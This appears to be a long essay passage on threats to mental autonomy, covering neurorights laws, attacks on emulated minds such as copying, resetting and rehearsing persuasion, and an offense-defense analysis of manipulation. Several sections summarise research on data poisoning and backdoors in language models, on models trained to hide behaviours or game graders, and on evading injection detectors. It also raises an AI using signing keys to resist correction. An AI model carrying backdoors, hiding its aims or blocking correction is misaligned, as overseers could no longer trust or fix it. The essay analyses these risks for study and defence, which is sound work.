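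At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it might not apply to a company that used the data just to infer moods. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. These laws mainly govern reading data from the brain, so they would do little about a stimulator that changed someone's motives without collecting any data.

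UNESCO's member states adopted a broader but non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers mental integrity and freedom of thought as well as privacy, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

Some legal scholars object that new "neurorights" are unnecessary. International law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects mental integrity. Chile's constitution protected psychological integrity long before 2021, and the court in Girardi's case also relied on the existing right to privacy and on rules about research. Adding new rights could weaken the old ones by implying that they don't cover the brain. Singling out neural data for special rules is also odd, because a company may learn more about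 someone's mood from their messages than from a cheap headset.

Defenders of neurorights reply that courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought prohibits, and that companies need clearer rules before they sell millions of devices. Critics seem right that the older rights are broad enough to cover a hijacked stimulator, but their objection is weaker on enforcement. Girardi could sue because he knew that Emotiv had his data, but someone whose stimulator has changed their motives may see nothing to complain about. A legal duty to keep logs and let independent doctors inspect them would help such a person more than a new right that only they could invoke.

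## Tampering with emulated and digital minds

An attacker who hijacks a brain implant still faces a single brain, which remembers what happens to it and can't be restarted. A digital mind lacks both protections, because whoever controls its computer can save its entire state to a file and treat the file like any other software. Each operation in the table has legitimate uses.

| Operation | Ordinary use | Use in an attack |
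|---|---|---|
| Copying | Making a backup, or letting one mind do several jobs at once | Stealing a mind to question it or experiment on it |
| Pausing | Moving the mind to another computer | Stopping it from calling for help |
| Resetting | Undoing damage | Erasing its memory of a failed attack |
| Editing | Repairing faults | Changing beliefs, desires or loyalties directly |
| Running in isolation | Testing an update safely | Controlling everything the mind sees and hears |

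Researchers already do all of this to AI models. Nobody can do it to an emulation, a digital mind that copies a particular brain, because none exists yet. Editing would probably be the hardest of the five. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, assumes that people will be able to copy emulations and change their speed, but will still understand brains too poorly to make more than limited tweaks. If so, an attacker couldn't write a belief into an emulation, but could copy and reset it to learn by trial and error how to persuade it.

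### Rehearsing an attack on copies

Suppose an attacker steals a copy of an emulated bank official and wants her to approve a fraudulent transfer. He has 10,000 different messages, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading her. If he could send the real official only five before she became suspicious, his chance of success would be about 0.05 percent. With the copy, he can send a message, note the response, reset her and send the next. The chance that at least one message works is

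1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

He then sends the real official only the message that worked, so she never sees the failed attempts that might have put her on guard. With 30,000 messages, his chance of finding one that works would be about 95 percent.

Holding 10,000 ten-minute conversations with one copy would take 69 days at human speed. It would take 100 minutes if the copy ran 1,000 times faster, a speed that Hanson considers, or ten minutes with 10,000 human-speed copies at once. Tests on this scale are already routine with AI models. For example, Cetoli (2026) ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 language models in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*.

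The calculation assumes that the messages succeed or fail independently. If all 10,000 are variations on one bad idea, they may do little better than the first ten. The attacker must also recognize success, which is easy for a bank transfer but harder for a lasting change of values, since he would have to keep the copy running to see whether the change lasted. The copy must also respond as the original would. It might become suspicious if it noticed that her friends had stopped answering, and it goes out of date as the original keeps learning after the theft.

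A "1 in 10,000 chance" can also mean two things. One message in 10,000 may reliably work on this official, or any message may work once in 10,000 tries, depending on chance events in her mind. In the second case, the successful message had worked on a copy only by luck and would almost certainly fail on the original. The attacker can find out which is true by sending that message to 100 fresh copies.

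Saving partial progress would make the search far more efficient. Suppose the official must trust the attacker, believe his story, skip a security check and approve the transfer, and each of these four steps has a 1 in 10 chance of success. A whole conversation then succeeds 1 time in 10,000. But if the attacker saves the copy after each successful step and returns to that point after each failure, he needs about ten tries per step, or 40 in all.

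The official could protect herself by always asking a colleague before a large transfer. The attacker would then also need a copy of the colleague, or an imitation good enough to fool the official's copy.

Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the copies' software would show how loyal they were. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, which would prevent "ideological drift". This would defeat slow manipulation, because no copy would last long enough for it to work. But a message that worked on one fresh copy would probably work on all the later ones, since none would remember the previous attack.

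The tests could also harm the copies, which may be conscious, and a record of what broke their loyalty would be valuable to a thief. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* adds a commercial reason to save emulations regularly, which is to restart each one from the moment when it was most productive. The files an attacker needs might therefore exist even if nobody made them for security tests.

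### Computer security and the case for open code

An attacker needs a copy of a mind to rehearse on it, so much of the danger depends on computer security. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, warned that anyone with access to the system running an emulation could erase or change it, and that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". A person whose mind was copied would not notice any loss.

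In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) applied the same concern to society as a whole. They argued that the risks of emulation are closely tied to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security, particularly to whether people can enforce property rights in computing time. Emulation seems comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilize relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. For instance, a thief who took over a data center could fill it with copies of one stolen engineer or one loyal soldier.

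Eckersley and Sandberg's case for publishing emulation software also depends on whether defenders can keep the computers secure. If they can, publishing should make the technology safer, but if computers are unavoidably insecure, it may make the technology more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favored openness because some arguments suggest that good security is possible.

The software could be published while brain scans stayed secret, so outsiders could search the program for hidden ways to spy on or edit a mind. But anyone who stole a scan would already have the software to run it, so the case for openness weakens as scans become easier to steal.

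Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would also make 10,000 rehearsals more expensive.

### Poisoned data and hidden traits

Some attacks on digital minds don't require access to the computer. AI models learn from data that outsiders can influence, so researchers can already test how well such attacks work, whether or not the models have minds.

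In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They seeded the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever they encountered the phrase. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

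Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, poisoning a large model takes about as much effort as poisoning a small one. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with more targeted backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, added by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

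A reader could see that the gibberish documents were strange, but the data used in subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, look innocent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often, although its training data never mention cats.

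Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It occurred when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters called an adapter. It was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of their answers when they saw the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent when they saw none. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, though, because the researchers couldn't fully explain earlier results with OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't reveal how it fine-tunes them.

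Adding clean training data can make hidden poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the student answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

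Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in the data links the teacher's oddity to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the name or the oddity, so a model can learn the link. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who added clean text after the poisoning and didn't match it to the poisoned text.

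The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained all the parameters of a small image classifier on pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier then misread 9.8 percent of other patched digits as 7s. Adding correctly labeled pictures without patches to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent. They also trained a language model on examples of gaming a test, together with an instruction that asked for this behavior. Adding clean examples raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. Someone who tested only the poisoned examples would therefore have underestimated the danger.

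These results may not apply to emulations. An AI model learns by adjusting its parameters to fit its training data, whereas an emulation would presumably learn as a brain does, and reading 250 strange documents doesn't make people talk gibberish. Subliminal learning also requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, a condition that two people never meet but two copies of one emulation would. Nobody knows whether one copy's writings could pass hidden traits to another, and there is reason to doubt it because the effect is fragile in AI models.

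### Checking and restoring a mind

Defenders can adapt many of the methods that protect ordinary software. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every bit of a file. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash. A friend of the emulated official could record the hash of her file today and check next week that the file still gives the same hash. The friend would have to keep the record out of the attacker's reach, or the attacker could replace both the file and the record.

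A check that rejected every change would also block repairs, so developers use signed updates. A developer calculates the hash of the new version and signs it with a secret key. The computer checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses any update without a valid one. An attacker without the secret key can't forge a signature, but he might reinstall an old version that the developer signed before discovering a flaw in it. The computer can prevent this by keeping a version counter that never goes backward.

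An operator might show inspectors an intact file while running an altered one. Hardware attestation addresses this with a tamper-resistant chip, which hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in. The friend first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the report, so the operator can't reuse an old report. If the chip and its manufacturer are trustworthy, she knows what software the computer loaded.

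Finding that the official's mind is unaltered doesn't establish that her surroundings are real, since an unaltered mind could be living in a false world. The official can't reliably make the check herself, because an operator who controls everything she sees can show her a fake report. She needs someone outside the operator's control to check for her.

Encrypted computation would stop the operator from reading the official's mind. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add an encrypted 4 to an encrypted 5 without decrypting either number, and whoever has the key can decrypt the answer, 9. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), an informal blog post, quotes someone who built an encrypted neural network as saying that the method either restricts the possible calculations or is absurdly slow. Eckersley was more optimistic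 in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He said that computers could use encryption throughout, but that nobody built them that way because they would be less convenient.

Even perfect encryption wouldn't prevent rehearsal. An operator who couldn't read the official's file could still save it, write to her as an ordinary stranger, read her reply and restore the saved file to try again. Blocking this would require tamper-resistant hardware that couldn't run the same saved state twice. That hardware would also make it harder to restore her from a backup.

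Backups allow recovery if at least one predates the attack. If the official keeps daily backups for 30 days but discovers a change 60 days after it was made, every remaining backup contains the change. Restoring an old backup also erases everything she has learned and any friendships she has formed since then. And each backup is another copy that someone could steal and use to rehearse attacks.

Comparing copies of a digital mind can reveal which one someone has altered. If two copies with the same history answer a question differently, someone may have altered at least one of them, though random variation in how they run could also explain the difference. A third copy can suggest which one was altered. The method becomes less useful as the copies accumulate different experiences, since these can also make them disagree. It fails if the attacker altered the file from which all the copies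 were made.

### Whether models notice changes to themselves

If outside checks fail, a mind might still notice that something is wrong. Researchers test this in language models by recording the internal activity associated with a concept, such as bread, adding it while the model processes something else, and asking whether the model detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time when it was injected at the best place and strength.

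Models can have more information about such changes than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one open model detected 10.8 percent of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that leads it to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 percent, with false alarms in 7.3 percent of trials without an injection. They suspect that training models to deny having inner states also teaches them to deny real disturbances. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised another model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent by prompting it with a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

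In these experiments, the researchers asked about tampering or warned the model that it might happen, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Cetoli replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The models stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1 percent of replies. The swaps still disturbed all 19 models. Their next words became harder to predict, and most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. When models did comment, they usually invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Cetoli didn't test the largest models, but *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned edits to its earlier conversation less than 1 percent of the time unless someone asked.

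An attacker can also make a forced action seem intended. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The surgical patients made a similar mistake when they believed they had moved, though stimulation had only made them want to.

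Noticing an intrusion doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts, and the best detected 95.5 percent with no false alarms. They then injected five of the trained models with patterns that pushed toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than they had before the training. For one, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent. Part of the reason is that the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained ones gave a fluent wrong answer. Detection could also be evaded. One trained model noticed only 1 to 9 percent of injections when the patterns were calculated by certain other methods.

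Training, unlike concept injection, can change a model's behavior permanently. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that gets a model to describe behaviors it has learned. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden behavior and trained not to confess. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. In another model, which researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviors but never the aim behind them.

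Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same kind of adapter on seven other behaviors. The adapter missed some and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own version detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the model's training data, which a victim of secret tampering may not have. These methods also alter a mind to make it report on itself, so a corrupt investigator might be able to use one to produce a false confession from an emulated person.

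### Telling learning from corruption

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but a mind that learns changes all the time. If the official's hash on Friday differs from Monday's, she may have read a book, or someone may have edited her loyalties. Any change produces a new hash, so comparing hashes can't show which of these happened.

Defenders could in principle rule out secret edits to an emulated person by replaying her week. They would start from a trusted copy made on Monday, feed it a recording of everything she saw and heard, and compare the result with her file from Friday. If the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and the replay uses the same random numbers, the two files should match exactly unless someone edited hers. The replay would take about as much computing as the original week, and if the copy is conscious, it would go through any suffering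 a second time. A thief could also use the recordings to build a very good model of her.

Even an exact match would show only that the changes came from her experiences, not whether those experiences were deceptive. An AI model trained on 250 poisoned documents passes the same test, because it learned its backdoor through normal training. An attack can therefore destroy mental autonomy while leaving integrity intact, if integrity means changing only in authorized ways.

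An inspector could instead examine what changed and judge whether it should have. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this on updates to a small model that writes code. Some updates contained a backdoor that redirected the code's web requests to a different address. A script summarized each update's parameter changes on one page, and a language model read that page with a short description of the update's intended purpose. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description listed the redirection as intended, it flagged 1 of the 47.

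In the last result, the same change was an attack under one brief and routine maintenance under the other, so the problem can't be purely technical. The method missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address and all 48 that came in adapters. Bulut didn't test it against attackers trying to evade detection. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor like the main one, only about 4 percent of the warnings would be genuine.

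Nobody can specify what a person should learn from an ordinary week the way a company can specify a software update. The official could instead set some limits in advance, such as that no single conversation should change whom she trusts with her money. An inspector could then look for changes that crossed those limits, if brain science had advanced enough to find them in her file. She could also freeze her deepest values, but this would preserve any mistakes in them, as would other permanent commitments people might make about their own minds.

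### Who controls the hardware and the keys

Signed updates protect a mind from everyone except the people who can sign them. If the official's developer signs an update that makes her obedient, her computer will accept it and the result will pass every later check. The owner of the hardware can pause or delete her without any key. Tamper-resistant chips only shift part of this control to the company that makes them.

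Sandberg proposed that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists other rights that its author suggested in 2010, including full access to one's own source code and the right not to have it manipulated against one's will. Such rights would require the official's consent for any edit. But if she held the only signing key, an attacker could practice on a copy of her until he found a way to make her use it.

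She could divide the power to sign among five people and require three signatures. An attacker would then have to corrupt three of them, but any three could also block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. The case for letting a mind control its own keys is weaker for an AI system whose values may be faulty than for an emulation of a competent adult, because the AI could use its keys to stop anyone from correcting it.

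Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that legal rights would be enough, since imperfect people would have to enforce them. He calls someone extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish, only one party can provide it, and that party is free to withhold it. In his main thought experiment, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but will implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world is perfectly just, but not if everyone is cruel. In a world like ours, he thinks it depends on whether institutions can keep people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

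He finds little evidence that licenses, inspectors or ethics boards would manage this. Child protection agencies, for example, have a poor record in several of the studies he cites. He therefore suggests that emulations who earn money could hire competing protection agencies and switch if one treated them badly. They might also be able to choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. Agencies and countries would then profit from treating emulations well and wouldn't need to be unusually virtuous.

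Competition would help with neglect and high prices, but less with tampering. An agency that could edit the official could make her content to stay. If she did leave, the agency could keep a copy of her, and it would be very hard to prove that it had deleted every copy. Emulations who earned nothing couldn't hire an agency. Chomanski accepts that emulated animals couldn't either, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

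Competing agencies would protect the official better if no single one had full control over her. One could run her hardware, a second could hold her signing keys, and a third could check the attestation reports and keep her backups. At least two of them would then have to collude to edit her without being caught, although the third could still rehearse on her backups if it could decrypt them. She would also need a court that could force the first agency to release her, and that power would give the court some power over her.

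## Whether attackers or defenders would win at technological maturity

At technological maturity, anyone with enough resources could build every weapon and defense that physics allows, so nobody could win a contest over minds by inventing a better weapon. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, new technology has often upset established powers, and this source of disruption would disappear. Whichever side had the advantage by then might keep it for a very long time.

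### The strategy-stealing assumption

One argument for a draw is that both sides would have equal technology. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that doesn't pursue its users' goals) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a corresponding strategy that would gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, computing power and other resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want.

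The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any mark, ignore it, and use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

The reasoning applies only roughly to the real world. It works best when rivals have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. It can fail if one group threatens to destroy things that everyone wants, since others may be unwilling to make the same threat. But if the reasoning held, manipulators who started with a tenth of the world's resources could expect to end up with about a tenth of the influence, because the holders of every other tenth could do whatever the manipulators did.

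That would limit manipulators' power without protecting anyone's mental autonomy. If every group manipulated the others equally well, each might keep its share of influence while nobody kept control of their own values. Honest people might also refuse to copy a dishonest strategy. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists rules against lying, cheating and stealing among the ways good values could be at a disadvantage.

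Wei Dai raised a different objection, that people make mistakes and an AI that defers to them will respect those mistakes. A user who can't understand a rival's subtle strategy may not let her AI copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI whose user asks it to acquire flexible influence for her and make sure she stays in control of that influence, not one that follows narrow orders such as to start a car company. That answers much of the objection, but only for users who give such a broad instruction. Christiano himself worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

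### How persuasion could break the symmetry

Christiano describes two ways persuasion could make the assumption false. One is that it makes people a weak point in their own defenses. Suppose a woman's AI manages her fortune and does whatever she wants. An attacker who can't defeat the AI can try to change what she wants, and if that works, the AI will spend her fortune on the attacker's cause. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such person for an attacker to target. The woman could stay safe by talking to nobody, but most people would find that terrible, and the paperclip AI doesn't need to isolate anyone to protect its goal.

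The other is that some values may be easier to spread than others. For the same spending, a creed that promises certainty might win twice as many converts as a view that recommends patience and doubt, and people who hold that view can't copy the creed's message without abandoning their own. This asymmetry could also favor good values. In the conspiracy theory experiments, arguing for the true side more often produced very large changes in belief. But those theories made factual claims that an AI could rebut with evidence, which is much harder to do with values.

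Wei Dai adds that people who think their values are final are easier to protect from persuasion than people who are still learning. Someone who is sure that only the glory of his god is worth pursuing can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. He loses little in practical terms, because his AI can still study physics, finance and war for him. Someone uncertain about ethics who did the same would lose arguments and experiences she needs.

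A small advantage of this kind could have large effects over time. If half of a population had permanently closed its values to change, and 5 percent of the rest did the same each decade, the open-minded share would fall to 30 percent after a century and 4 percent after five centuries. If 1 percent of the closed group reopened their minds each decade, the open-minded share would instead settle at about 17 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether anyone can leave the closed group.

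Uncertainty about ethics also makes people easier to threaten. Wei Dai gives the example of an attacker who threatens to torture many simulated people. The threat would not work on someone certain that enough happiness can outweigh suffering, since he could use the resources the attacker demanded to create happy people instead, but it may work on someone who suspects that only preventing suffering matters.

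Wei Dai says he might be willing to manipulate people whose values seemed very likely to be wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. He expects to be at a disadvantage because they could defend themselves more easily. If many people reasoned as he does, uncertainty about ethics would not stop them from trying to manipulate others.

Carlsmith distinguishes these problems from ordinary arms races. Two countries that build huge arsenals would both prefer smaller ones, so a reliable agreement would help both. But an agreement can't fix a contest with someone who values the fighting or the growth for its own sake. His extreme case is agents with "locust-like" values, who care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Similarly, a movement that valued winning converts above everything else would have no reason to sign a treaty against manipulation.

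### The pessimistic argument

The argument that attackers would win needs five premises.

1. With mature technology, an attacker can find a message or an edit that would change almost any mind's values.
2. Defenders can't reliably tell such a message from an honest argument.
3. People who want to go on learning can't avoid such messages by withdrawing from contact.
4. Changing what people want also changes what their AI systems do.
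5. The changes last.

If all five are true, influence over the future passes to the best manipulators and to people who closed their minds early.

The claim that almost any mind's values can be changed is unproven for humans, since no experiment has come close to testing it. It is much more plausible for digital minds, although an attacker would still need access to the mind's file and enough understanding to edit it. The argument could also work with a weaker claim, because a small, steady push in one direction might be enough over centuries.

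Whether defenders can recognize a manipulative message depends on the subject, and moral theories are the hardest to check. Another AI safety researcher suggested to Wei Dai that a defender's AI could warn its user that a letter looked one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite. Wei Dai answered that the second warning would apply to nearly every moral question, since people can fall for bad counterarguments too, and that reading the counterarguments found by the user's own AI would not be safe either. The warning would still be useful, because someone who learns that she could be convinced of either side has good reason to distrust her judgment and put off the decision.

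The claim about withdrawal is too strong, because people can learn from others without reading whatever strangers send them. Christiano argues that messages differ from bullets because attackers usually can't force someone to look at them. A cautious person could choose in advance whom to talk to and when, and still hear a wide range of views. But she would miss some things that only outsiders could teach her, and attackers could target the people she trusted.

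How an AI system responds to its user is a design choice. An AI that discounted its user's opinions after a suspicious conversation, as Christiano proposed, could also delay any large transfer of her money, which would weaken the attack on her fortune. But this would also give the AI some power to overrule her, and a bad AI could use suspected manipulation as an excuse to ignore her honest changes of mind.

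Most measured persuasive effects wear off within months. Mature technology could let people make their beliefs permanent, so whether the effects last would depend partly on whether laws and customs allow this. Permanence is therefore the easiest of the five premises for a society to make false, because it can forbid irreversible changes without knowing which arguments are manipulative. The argument is thus far from proven, but it is strongest where values are at stake and mistakes can't be undone.

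### The optimistic argument

The case for defenders has four premises.

1. Everyone has an AI helper as capable and well informed as any attacker's.
2. People can verify who sent a message and how the sender produced it.
3. Anyone who feels outmatched can withdraw without losing their safety or property.
4. No message can move a careful mind very far.

If these are true, manipulation will usually cost more than it gains.

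At technological maturity, people could still have unequal defenses even if the best designs were available to all, because computing power would cost money. Suppose 1,000 people each use one unit of computing power for defense, and an attacker has 100 units. The group has ten times as much computing power as the attacker, but he can direct 100 times as much at one person as she has to defend herself. She could match him only if the group pooled its defenses, and whoever ran the shared defense could turn it against her.

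A filter can't distinguish a sincere friend's moral arguments from an attacker's if both push equally hard in the same direction. Verified channels would solve this problem. Tamper-resistant hardware might be able to prove that the friend wrote the messages himself, or that his AI had no instructions to choose arguments for their effect on the reader. People could then ignore messages without such proof. But the hardware couldn't prove that nobody had manipulated the friend beforehand, and a sincere message can still be wrong.

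Withdrawal is the most reliable defense for people who can manage it, because it works even if their helper can't recognize any manipulative arguments. But they need someone to protect them and their property while they are away.

A low limit on how much persuasion can change a mind would make the other defenses less important, but no one has established such a limit for human values. Digital minds would still need other defenses even if such a limit existed, because someone could edit them directly.

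The table shows what else each premise requires.

| Premise | Defender parity | Early adoption | Restraint by rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal AI helpers | Needed by definition | People must have a helper before a manipulator convinces them to refuse one | Rulers must not keep the best systems for themselves |
| Verified channels | Not needed to check a signature, but needed to find hidden flaws in the hardware | Enough senders must use them for people to ignore everyone else | Rulers must not forge proofs or force others to |
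| Option to withdraw | Needed to guard property from attack | People must withdraw before an attacker changes their values | Rulers must let people leave and keep what they own |
| Limits on persuasion | Not needed if the limit is low enough | Not needed | Needed to prevent direct tampering |

Every row includes restraint by rulers, which no technical defense can provide. Whether offense or defense has the advantage may also depend on the kind of attack. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, a defense that stops mass propaganda may fail against patient persuasion by a friend.

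### Many equal powers

Defenders have their best chance of parity with attackers in a world of many communities with similar resources. People could compare protections and move to a safer community, and a treaty could ban the forms of manipulation that leave everyone worse off. Defenders would probably do well on practical matters, but moral persuasion would remain a problem, and closed communities might slowly gain on open ones, as Wei Dai fears.

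The equality might not last either. Ideological groups with more members have more money and more records of how people react to arguments, so they can build better persuasion tools and recruit still more members. The strategy-stealing assumption covers groups of similar size, and doesn't prevent a large group from gaining more than its share. The world could then end up with a few very powerful ideologies.

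For digital minds, closed values would be an even bigger advantage. A mind that considered its values final could use a simple integrity check to reject any change to the part of its file that stored them, if it knew where that was, while a mind that wanted to keep learning would have to accept changes that no check could fully judge. The closed mind could also fill rented computers with identical copies of itself, a strategy others could match only by giving up their variety. Equal powers could protect their own computers, but none of them could force another to delete a stolen copy that the other was using to rehearse attacks.

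### One dominant power

If one government or company controlled nearly everything, outside manipulators would matter much less. The ruler could enforce a ban on the tools of manipulation or use them on everyone else. Ordinary people couldn't have defender parity against such a ruler, and they could withdraw only with the ruler's permission, so their protection would depend almost entirely on the ruler's restraint.

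The ruler's mind would then become the most valuable target, because anyone who changed it would redirect everything the ruler controlled. Advisers, relatives and the ruler's AI would all have opportunities to try. A frightened ruler might respond by permanently locking in his values, including the mistaken ones. Dividing power among several people who relied on different AI systems would be safer, though they could still agree to abuse that power.

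Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like values from taking over. He also finds such limits frightening, since the people who enforced them might create a totalitarian or stagnant world. He is unsure whether anyone could maintain that much control for long, even with mature technology, because values can drift and conflicts can arise within the ruling group.

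Digital minds would be more exposed than humans under a dominant power, because a ruler who controlled their hardware and signing keys could edit them directly instead of persuading them. Their best protection might be commitments that bound the ruler before he became dominant, such as having several independent parties hold the keys, but a ruler strong enough to seize the keys could break those commitments. This gap between digital minds and humans would shrink if mature neurotechnology let the ruler edit brains as easily as files.

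### A transition in which attack tools arrive first

Attackers could do lasting damage before technology matures, even if defenders would win afterwards. *Risks from AI persuasion* points to strong demand for persuasive AI from digital advertising, worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and from propaganda, worth tens of billions. It adds that such tools would take several years to spread and have an effect, so they matter mainly if AI develops relatively slowly. A very fast transition would leave less time for persuasion to reshape society, but also less time for people to adopt defenses.

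People can recover from a period of weak defenses if their changes of mind are reversible. The worst case is that manipulation becomes powerful at about the same time as people gain the ability to make their beliefs permanent. Even a perfect firewall that arrived a year later would then only protect the implanted beliefs from criticism. During such a transition, a temporary ban on irreversible changes to values might do more good than a better filter and would be easier to write, but it would depend on rulers not exempting themselves.

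In his earlier paper for Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, many choices will become hard to reverse even if humans stay in charge, which is another reason to focus on the transition.

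Attack tools for digital minds will almost certainly come first, because whoever ran the first emulation could save, copy and reset it from the first day. Integrity checks would be available too, but the operator would decide whether to use them, and laws giving the emulation a say would probably take years. If any of today's AI systems are minds, they are already in this position, and their protections serve their owners and users rather than themselves.

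### A mistaken ethics that persuades everyone

The balance between attackers and defenders would not matter if everyone's well-meaning AI made the same mistake. An aligned AI might develop an ethical theory that was wrong but extremely convincing, and sincerely explain it to anyone who asked. Firewalls that screened for hostile intent would detect none, and a defender's AI with similar training might find the theory just as convincing.

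Training could easily produce such an AI. An obvious way to make a model better at moral philosophy is to have professional philosophers grade its arguments. That rewards arguments that seem good to philosophers, whether or not they are correct. If the model can make equally impressive cases for ten theories, only one of them true, the argument with the highest grade will defend a false theory nine times out of ten. Philosophers' judgment is presumably better than that, but nobody knows by how much, and a model that became very good at impressing them could make their judgment worse.

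Developers would like an AI that is good at finding correct answers and bad at convincing people of wrong ones. One proposal is to penalize a model in training whenever it wins people's approval for an answer that is provably wrong. Models that learn to misbehave in one narrow way often start misbehaving in others, so a model that learned not to mislead people about mathematics might also become less misleading about ethics. The proposal's author doubts it would work. The model might learn which subjects people can check and remain just as persuasive on the rest.

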